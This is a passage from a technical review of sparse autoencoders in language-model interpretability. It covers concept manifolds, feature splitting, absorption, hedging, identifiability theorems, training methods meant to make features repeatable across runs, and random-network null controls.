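### Concepts that lie on curves

A single concept can fill a plane if its values vary continuously, so twenty features could plausibly lie in one plane. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled template sentences with different ages, temperatures, colours or days and collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days of the week formed a loop. Those for colours formed a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. The researchers call these shapes manifolds, meaning curved structures with few dimensions inside a space with many more. When they moved an activation from the average for one value towards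 the average for a neighbouring one, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

An SAE can represent a loop in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the plane containing the loop, and the latents' values give the position on it. As in the opening example, the group can often be rotated without losing accuracy. In what they call tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the loop. In the extreme case, shattering, hardly any two latents fire together. Seven tiles seem natural for the days of the week, but a range of temperatures has no natural boundaries between tiles. A third possibility is dilution, in which many overlapping latents fire at each point and no small group accounts for the shape.

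In experiments on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, capture was best at about k = 4. Smaller values shattered the shapes, and larger ones diluted them.

The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then rebuilt each shape from a growing number of its most useful latents. Accuracy kept rising even when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupied, which indicates dilution. In most SAEs, some latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others responded to the decade. Someone who inspected only the last-digit latents would be unlikely to guess that the model places years along a curve.

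Bhalla and colleagues conclude that we should expect instability across runs, because different starting weights can lead to different but equally good bases or tilings. Their main experiments compare SAE designs rather than seeds, so this is a plausible inference for now. It also needs to be consistent with Lim and colleagues' finding that latents in crowded regions are *more* likely to reappear in another run. Both can be true if latents in crowded regions pass the 0.7 rule easily. With eight latents spaced evenly around a circle, every direction is within 22.5° of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.92. A second run could therefore place all its boundaries differently and still match every latent.

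If the meaningful unit is a group of latents, researchers need a way to find the groups. Comparing decoder cosines worked poorly, because latents that cover different parts of one shape can point in quite different directions. Looking at which latents fire together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude one another after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. It recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

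### Splitting and the choice of dictionary size

The dictionaries compared so far have the same number of latents, but researchers must choose that number, and their choice changes the features. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had three in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had two latents for tokens that start with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Such splits do little harm, because the resulting latents are easy to recognise and either level of detail may suit a given task.

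Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether an SAE of some size finds the correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, but if it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now added twice.

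Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no match above 0.7 in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, not just coarser versions of large ones.

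A larger dictionary can lower its sparsity penalty by replacing underlying features with combinations of them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with perpendicular directions. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square" at a value of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own vector, so it can reconstruct the blue square just as exactly with one latent active at √2 ≈ 1.41. The sparsity objective therefore favours the nine combinations over the six underlying features, even if colour and shape vary independently. The "blue square" vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so a matching threshold of 0.7 would accept it as a match for either.

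Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It described 49,152 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for Android broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine the contents of small ones.

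However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Some of the rest may be noise, and some may be specific to Einstein. The fact that the Einstein vector can be written as a sum also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds it that way. Still, no dictionary size in the study gave a list of features that was both complete and atomic, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

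### Absorption

The blue square example assumed that colour and shape occur independently. When one feature always comes with another, the sparsity objective produces a less visible error, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. For example, the token "short" starts with S, so an accurate code would activate two latents, "starts with S" and "short". The SAE can instead use only the "short" latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to its decoder vector and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that token. The reconstruction is just as good and, as with the blue square, the L1 penalty is 1.41 instead of 2 if the two directions are perpendicular.

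Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect in a toy setting with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder vector became the sum of the two features.

They then found it in Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 in one public SAE looks like a good detector of words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero impaired the model's ability to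 name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector, setting the latent to zero had almost no effect. The first-letter information had therefore moved into the latent for "short".

They found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. The exceptions follow no obvious pattern, so someone reading a sample of latent 6510's activations would have no reason to suspect them. Absorption changes only the general latent's encoder and leaves its decoder vector intact. Two runs could therefore learn nearly the same decoder direction for "starts with S" even though different words activate the latent in each run, which is a reason to compare encoders as well as decoders.

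### Hedging

A smaller dictionary has less room for specialised latents such as "short", so it has less absorption. But it has more hedging, in which the latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced this distortion to the reconstruction error.

One of their toy cases is small enough to solve by hand. Two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, have length 1, and the SAE has a single latent, which uses the same unit vector to encode and decode. In 30% of inputs f₁ occurs alone, in 10% both occur, and the rest are empty. The ideal latent points along f₁ and ignores f₂. The latent with the lowest squared error leans about 17° towards f₂:

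| Input | Share of inputs | Error with latent along f₁ | Error with latent leaning towards f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 10% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones, so the best solution is slightly wrong on most inputs instead of badly wrong on a few. An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so the mixed latent fires no more often than the clean one. If f₂ tends to occur when f₁ is absent, the latent includes a negative component of f₂ instead.

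Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training it alongside an identical SAE without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old decoder vectors should lose those parts. The old vectors shifted more along the directions of the new latents than along random directions. The effect was by far the strongest in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents. It shrank as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried.

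Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing only the size reduces one problem but worsens the other. Hedging may also add to the differences between runs. If two small dictionaries leave out different features, the latents they share will mix in parts of different missing features.

### One dictionary, several codes

An answer is identifiable if the data and a set of assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. An SAE's dictionary is identifiable if every training run ends with nearly the same decoder vectors. Its codes are identifiable if every run also assigns nearly the same latent values to each activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines both by comparing independent runs on unlimited data, and allows vectors to differ in order and sign.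 Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which training must recover the true features that generated the activations. Agreement between runs is necessary for that but does not guarantee it, because every run could make the same mistake.

The opening example is a failure at the level of the dictionary. Four vectors in a plane show how the codes can fail even when the dictionary is fixed:

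d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The activation (3, 3) equals 3d₁ + 3d₂ and also, to within rounding, 2.24d₃ + 2.24d₄. Both codes have two active latents and no negative values, so two SAEs with this dictionary could represent the same activation with entirely different features.

The classical safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao used in 2005 to show when sparse codes can be recovered. A dictionary D has it if, for some δ below 1,

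(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of nonzero values. In words, adding up any small set of decoder vectors gives a result about as long as the code itself, as would happen exactly if the vectors were perpendicular. It follows that no two codes can give the same reconstruction. Suppose z and z′ each have at most k nonzero values and Dz = Dz′. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero values, and D turns it into a vector of length zero. If the property holds for codes with up to 2k nonzero values, the left-hand inequality forces the difference itself to be zero, so z = z′. In the four-vector example the difference between the codes is (3, 3, −2.24, −2.24). Its length is about 5.3, but it rebuilds to nothing, so the property fails.

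Checking the property directly is infeasible for a real SAE, because with 4,096 latents and k = 40 there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets of active latents. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version that covers only the sets that occur in the data, combined two at a time. They also use it to design a more repeatable SAE.

Their impossibility theorem generalises the four-vector example. It states that, for some dictionary of unit vectors, every continuous encoder that uses at most k latents and reconstructs every activation to within some tolerance has an alternative. The alternative is also continuous, uses at most k latents and gives exactly the same reconstructions, but it activates a different set of latents on at least one input. The theorem requires k to be at least 2, no larger than the number of dimensions, and at least 2 less than the number of latents. It also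 requires some reconstruction to use the plane in which the ambiguity lies.

The proof places every decoder vector in a single subspace of k dimensions. One set of k vectors forms a basis for it. Replacing two of them with two others in the same plane, as d₃ and d₄ replace d₁ and d₂ above, gives another basis. Any reconstruction has an exact code in each basis. The original code cannot have the same active set as both of these codes, so at least one of them provides the alternative encoder. Nelson and colleagues note that the underlying fact has long been known in sparse coding, and checked the formal statement in the proof language Lean.

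The theorem establishes that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but it says little about the SAEs that people train, for three reasons:

- It asserts only that such a dictionary exists. For an SAE with k = 40 on a model with 768 dimensions, the construction would squeeze all the decoder vectors into 40 dimensions, and the SAE could not reconstruct ordinary activations well.
- The alternative code may contain negative values, which ReLU and TopK SAEs do not allow. With the four vectors above, (1, 0) is simply d₁, but writing it with d₃ and d₄ takes 1.49 of one and −0.75 of the other.
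- The alternative encoder can be any continuous function. Nothing in the theorem implies that training a one-layer encoder would ever arrive at it.

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether trained SAEs have unstable codes. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M. After the best pairing, the decoder vectors of two runs had an average absolute cosine of 0.81. But of all the latents active in either run on a given activation, only 40% were active in both, or about 23 of each run's 40. The dictionaries also differed, so not all of this disagreement comes from the codes. A test on artificial data separates the two effects better. SAEs that allowed negative values learned dictionaries with an average cosine of 0.94, yet the overlap between their active latents was only 49%. When the researchers replaced the encoders with a slower step-by-step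 search over the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91%. In this test, then, a good code was nearly unique, but the one-layer encoders failed to find it.

The same paper also proves that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if they satisfy the approximate isometry property, reconstruct every activation closely enough, and produce sufficiently varied codes. But at k = 40, the conditions of the proof imply that no reconstruction error may exceed about 0.7% of the maximum activation length, while the typical error of the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M was about 40%.

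The variety requirement is that, for each latent, the data must contain two activations whose codes share that latent and no other. An accurate dictionary with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" cannot meet this condition, because the first never fires without the second. A dictionary that has absorbed the general feature into the specific one can meet it. The theorem could therefore guarantee agreement between runs on the distorted dictionary but not on the accurate one.

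Researchers disagree about how much the ambiguity matters. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs pointing to different mechanisms cannot both be right. Bhalla and colleagues think different dictionaries may be equally valid descriptions of the same geometry. The disagreement is partly about what a dictionary is supposed to establish. In the opening example, both runs support the claim that the model uses a certain plane, but neither shows that 0° is a concept and 60° is not. Barez and colleagues recommend the more modest reading, which treats an SAE's features as one of several valid approximate decompositions.

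## Training changes meant to make features repeatable

Even if many dictionaries fit the same activations, researchers can try to make every training run learn the same one. Since 2025, several groups have restricted what an SAE may learn, changed the text it learns from, or combined the results of many runs. Most of these methods raise some measure of agreement between runs. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the features that the runs agree on.

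### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues, who proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, attribute instability to three properties of the standard TopK design. Their identifiable SAE changes all three.

Latents in a standard SAE cannot be negative, so if a language model uses both the positive and negative sides of a direction, the SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors. This can waste up to half of the dictionary. Opposite vectors also violate the conditions under which sparse-coding theory guarantees a unique solution. Nelson and colleagues therefore use AbsTopK, an existing rule that keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign.

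On its own, allowing negative latents can make codes more ambiguous. With three decoder vectors at 120° to one another, (2, 1, 0) is the only non-negative code with two active latents that exactly reconstructs the activation (1.5, 0.87). If latents can be negative, (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) also reconstruct it exactly.

The extra codes exist because the three vectors are far from perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues call this a problem of dictionary conditioning, and address it with their approximate isometry property, which covers the latents active on any two inputs together. For a set S of decoder vectors of length 1, they measure the departure from perfect isometry with a score that simplifies to

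R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j in S

The score is 0 if the vectors are all perpendicular. For the four vectors in a plane that gave (3, 3) two different codes, it is 1.32. Comparing pairs of inputs would be slow, so the researchers use a single input and take the 2k latents with the largest absolute pre-activations, which are the most likely to replace one another. Anyone can compute the score on a trained SAE, and adding it to the training loss with a weight of 0.1 pushes the decoder vectors apart.

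However, the score is an average, while the isometry condition concerns the worst case. In a set of 80 latents, one combination that cancels out completely adds only about 0.013 to the score, so a low score is encouraging but does not establish the condition that the uniqueness theorem requires. While formalising the theorem's proof in Lean after the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues found that their assumption about the variety of the codes was too weak, and replaced it.

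The last obstacle is the encoder, which computes each latent's pre-activation without regard to the others. The new encoder makes five passes:

z⁽ᵗ⁾ = AbsTopK(M z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + W_enc(h − b)), starting from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0

The learned matrix M lets the latents found in one pass correct the values in the next. For the input (1.5, 0.87), the simple encoder in the first section returned (1.5, 0, 0) and missed the second concept. Five passes give (1.97, 0.94, 0), close to the correct (2, 1, 0), when ReLU replaces AbsTopK and M is set by hand to subtract what the current code explains.

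On artificial data with 4,096 true features, the combination worked almost perfectly. Two runs agreed on 99.7% of their active latents, compared with 49% for AbsTopK alone, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. When the true features clustered together, the agreement was still 87%. Ordinary TopK SAEs did very badly on these data, but the true codes contained negative values, which a TopK SAE of that size cannot represent efficiently. The comparison with TopK is therefore more informative on real activations, such as those from Pythia-160M:

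| Version | Reconstruction error | Isometry score | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 40% |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 63% |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 53% |
| The same with five-pass encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 38% |

Allowing negative values, the simplest change, produced most of the gain in stability but reduced reconstruction accuracy somewhat. The isometry penalty improved the score it was designed to improve, but the overlap between runs fell. On DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the penalty raised the overlap from 52% to 59%, so its effect depends on the model. The five-pass encoder gave the best reconstructions but the least overlap. On Pythia, its latent values differed less between the two runs than TopK's did (a relative difference of 0.30 against 0.49), but this was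 not true on DINOv2.

No version beat TopK on both reconstruction and overlap, so the abstract's claim of "improved stability and reconstruction" is true only if the two improvements can come from different variants. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation, since the five-pass encoder can clearly represent good codes but different runs find different ones. The five-pass encoder adds only 10–15% to training time. Probes built on a few latents were between 90.6% and 90.9% accurate for all four versions. In a test of removing a misleading correlation from a classifier by setting latents to zero, TopK did best, scoring 0.38 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the changed versions. Nelson and colleagues think this test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" only when latents cannot go negative.

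### Decoder vectors made from data

An ordinary decoder vector can point anywhere, including into regions of activation space that the model never visits. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, removed most of that freedom for vision models. They grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and built every decoder vector from the cluster centres:

D = WC + Λ

Here the rows of C are the centres and the rows of D are the decoder vectors. Each row of W contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of real activations. The correction Λ lets each decoder vector move a limited distance away from its average. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

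On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched decoder vectors from different runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93. Explained variance barely changed, at 89.3% compared with 89.5%. None of the other training changes improved dictionary agreement this much on real activations with so little loss in reconstruction.

Part of the gain may come from how the decoder is initialised. In the published code, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each decoder vector starts as one of the cluster centres. If two runs use the same centres, they begin with identical dictionaries even if their seeds differ. Training a TopK SAE from the same centres would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

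The resulting dictionary is also more redundant. Its two most similar vectors had a cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. About a sixth of the vectors' total squared length lay along a single direction, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Nelson and colleagues penalise this kind of overlap because it makes codes ambiguous. Fel and colleagues measured the stability of the dictionary rather than the codes, so their result does not show whether two archetypal SAEs would activate the same latents on the same image.

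The method has not transferred easily to language. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstructions.

### Latents in a fixed order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, make the position of a latent matter. Their ordered SAE has to reconstruct an activation well from its first latent alone, from its first two, and so on:

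loss = Σ p(ℓ) · ‖h − reconstruction from the first ℓ latents‖²

The weights p(ℓ) set the importance of each length. The design extends the Matryoshka SAE, which applies the same idea to a handful of lengths and so leaves the latents within each block interchangeable.

The loss could help because it can rule out rotations as well as fix the order of the latents. Fixing the order alone would gain little, because the matching algorithms already ignore it. For example, a plain autoencoder with no sparsity and two latents, trained on points that form an ellipse in a plane, can rebuild the points exactly with any two independent axes. If the first latent must also rebuild them as well as possible on its own, it has to lie along the ellipse's long axis. If the axes must also be perpendicular, the second is fixed too. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for sparse dictionaries, assuming the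 true dictionary is already unique apart from order and scale.

In nine ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on Gemma-2 2B, the order of the latents was similar across runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were less stable, and average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. On Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs were more stable than Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen lengths only for roughly the first 128 latents. They also took more compute to train, and their reconstruction was slightly worse. A researcher who needs only the most important latents might accept these drawbacks, but the method does little to make the rare ones repeatable.

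### Text that the model wrote itself

The training text can matter as well as the SAE's design. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text unlike anything the language model handles well. They had each model generate about 100 million tokens from an empty prompt and trained SAEs on its activations for that text.

The comparison with instruction datasets, which contain tasks and model answers, only weakly supports the idea. On Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders trained from two seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on self-generated text and between 13% and 22% when trained on instruction data. On Pythia 1.4B, they shared 71% with self-generated text and also with two of the three instruction datasets.

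In all five models that Cho and colleagues tested, SAEs trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, shared more features across seeds than SAEs trained on self-generated text. SAEs trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, did so in four of the five. The generated text may have been too narrow. In Gemma 2B, for example, the opening tokens covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary. With only two seeds per condition, small differences mean little, but these results don't suggest that self-generated text makes features more repeatable than good web text.

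Self-generated text may still have other advantages. In 12 of 18 comparisons, classifiers trained on the SAEs' outputs were more accurate when the SAEs had been trained on self-generated text than on web text, so the less repeatable SAEs were often more useful in this experiment.

### Dictionaries assembled from many runs

A team that has enough compute for several training runs can also combine the resulting SAEs. In 2025, Soham Gadgil, Chris Lin and Su-In Lee proposed two ways to do this, naive bagging and boosting. Naive bagging trains SAEs from different seeds and puts all their latents into one large dictionary. This keeps features that only one run found, but it also keeps many near-copies of features that every run found. Boosting, in general, trains each new model on the errors left by the earlier ones.

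Gerasimov and colleagues pool decoder vectors from several TopK SAEs. To avoid duplicates, they add a vector only if its cosine similarity with every vector already in the pool is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the runs, build a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent features, and train it briefly on about two million tokens.

The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, even with a modest number of source runs. Its results on a standard set of tests were similar too:

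| Test | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe using one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading correlation from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one chosen classifier but not others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time.

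Other changes worked less well when Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on text. One gave more weight in the reconstruction error to directions in which activations vary little, on the reasoning that unstable features affect the ordinary error too slightly for training to correct them much. This change reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

Pooling avoids that tradeoff by using more computing power, about ten times as much as a single SAE when there are ten source runs. Because it selects for recurrence across runs, its high stability score is less impressive than it looks. Its good reconstruction is more informative, since selecting for recurrence did not guarantee it. During the final training, some latents drifted towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction, and a researcher looking for a rare feature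 might not want to discard them.

### From repeatable to true

A method can be repeatable and still give wrong results. Principal component analysis finds the same axes, apart from sign, each time it is run on the same data, but it cannot find more axes than the activations have dimensions. If a model stores its concepts in superposition, it will miss most of them on every run.

SAE training can have the same problem when a distorted feature gives a lower loss than the true one. In the earlier hedging example, the single latent with the lowest error was 17° away from the true feature, so better training would lead every seed to that same latent. Absorption is similar, because moving "starts with S" into the latent for "short" lowers the sparsity penalty in every run.

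A strong constraint can also increase agreement between runs by ruling out alternative solutions, whether or not they are worse. Of the methods that Fel and colleagues compared on DINOv2, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method, was the most repeatable, with a matched cosine of 0.93, but it explained only 55% of the variance.

Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs from the same seed on two different text collections. The latents came out in almost the same order, and the average matched cosine over the whole dictionary was 0.8. Much of this agreement was probably there before training, because the two runs shared starting values and the later latents had apparently changed little from them. The results are therefore not strong evidence that the features are independent of the training text.

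Artificial data allow a direct comparison between agreement and truth. Wang and colleagues generated activations from 100 known features and trained ten SAEs of each type:

| SAE type | Average cosine between runs | Average cosine with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed lengths | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordinary SAEs' features matched one another more closely than they matched the true features, so the SAEs agreed on some wrong directions. They also agreed with one another more than the Matryoshka SAEs did, although the Matryoshka SAEs were slightly more accurate. The ordered SAEs were closer to the true features than to one another, which can happen when each run makes different errors. Ranking the designs by repeatability would have correctly put the ordered SAEs first, but it would have badly underestimated their lead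 and put the other two in the wrong order.

Researchers who work on repeatability mostly accept this point. Nelson and colleagues call repeatability a "bare minimum" requirement and do not claim that their SAEs recover the true concepts. They argue that researchers can compare two runs even though nobody can observe a real language model's true concepts, and that if the runs disagree, at least one must be wrong.

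If two matched decoder vectors are 80° apart, at least one of them must be 40° or more from any feature that both are supposed to represent. The angle between them therefore sets a minimum on the error but no maximum, because two vectors can be close to each other and both far from the feature.

Repeatability is necessary for accuracy only in whole dictionaries, and only if a single correct dictionary exists. An individual latent can be accurate even if another run doesn't find it, for instance because the dictionary has too few latents to cover every feature and the other run used them for different ones. Where a concept fills a plane, requiring two runs to choose the same axes would add a convention rather than correct an error.

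Agreement between runs is better evidence for the features when it would have been unlikely if the features were wrong. It is weak evidence when the runs share a starting dictionary, and stronger when they use different seeds and training text. When Wang and colleagues changed both, their stability scores were 0.1 to 0.2 lower than for runs on the same text, so a good part of the agreement remained.

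Tests with known answers provide even stronger evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single latents could detect each object. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were 94% accurate and TopK SAEs 81%. The TopK result looks weak because each collage drew its objects from a set of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time. In a second test, archetypal decoder vectors also lay closer to the directions that image classifiers use to separate their classes. These results are separate evidence that the archetypal constraint improved the features as well as their repeatability, though only in vision models.

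The best evidence that repeatability carries some information about a language model comes from a control by Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same design and settings as for the real model. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable latents collapsed, leaving mostly unstable ones. The TopK procedure does not produce repeatable features from every network, so the repeatable features it finds in the real GPT-2 must depend on something the model learned.

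## Whether readable features beat random controls

A readable label and an accurate reconstruction are both easier to get than they seem. Text is full of patterns, so a latent that fires on almost any narrow set of tokens can be described, and a language model prompted for a description will produce one. Reconstruction is easy because a large dictionary has so many directions to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, which accounts for more than a tenth of the activation's squared length. If a search picked 20 directions one after another and each removed a tenth of what was left, only about 12% would remain (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so the random dictionary would explain about 88% of the variance without representing any concepts.

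A null control measures how high a score can be without the property researchers are looking for. They repeat the whole procedure on something that should lack that property, and count only the margin over the control as evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability research has produced many similar artefacts, and that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

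Researchers can randomise the language model to test whether an SAE's features depend on anything the model learned. They can also randomise part of the SAE to test whether the SAE learned anything from training.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with random weights matching the trained weights' mean and variance, and a similar one that kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). They also fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, to check that the interpretability scores could fall at all.

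For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random models' reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The random versions did relatively badly at the smallest model sizes, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer models. In one Pythia-1B variation, SAEs with a tiny dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed activations much less accurately, but their interpretability scores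 hardly changed.

The latents in trained and random models were different. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent fires on the word "small", and its description mentions adjectives of size. Another fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a latent that detects one word is easy to describe.

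Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the later title is about the metrics' failings instead. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the results are valid, but that the automatic interpretation pipeline partly explains them.

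### How structure in text survives a random network

A random network can produce readable latents because it does not destroy the patterns in its input. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, h = Dz, where z is the sparse code. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z

The dictionary has changed from D to WD, but the code is the same. An SAE trained on the output could therefore learn latents that fire on the same tokens as before, even though W contains no information about language.

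Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial activations through a small random network. The outputs still looked like sparse combinations. Outputs computed from Gaussian noise were almost as easy to encode sparsely, so random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

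If this explanation is right, random networks should do badly on concepts that no single token reveals, and they do. Shi and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model of chess games written as lists of moves. Reconstructing the board requires keeping track of the whole game. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on this task, and SAEs trained on a random network scored 0.01. Surface clues could still inflate the result. At layer 1, where linear probes found little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52, but their score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares.

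### Known features that SAEs fail to find

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the ideal settings for this data, with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8.

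When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3). TopK found 99.9% of the features, so the activations did contain enough information to identify them.

The researchers then varied the features' frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. Explained variance was 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages weight rare and common features equally. Because the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the most common 9% of features made up roughly 59% of all occurrences, while the rarest half made up less than 1%. The SAEs therefore captured much more of a typical activation than "9% of features" suggests, though the 9% figure would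 still matter to someone searching for a rare and dangerous concept. This argument does not apply to the first experiment, where all features were equally common.

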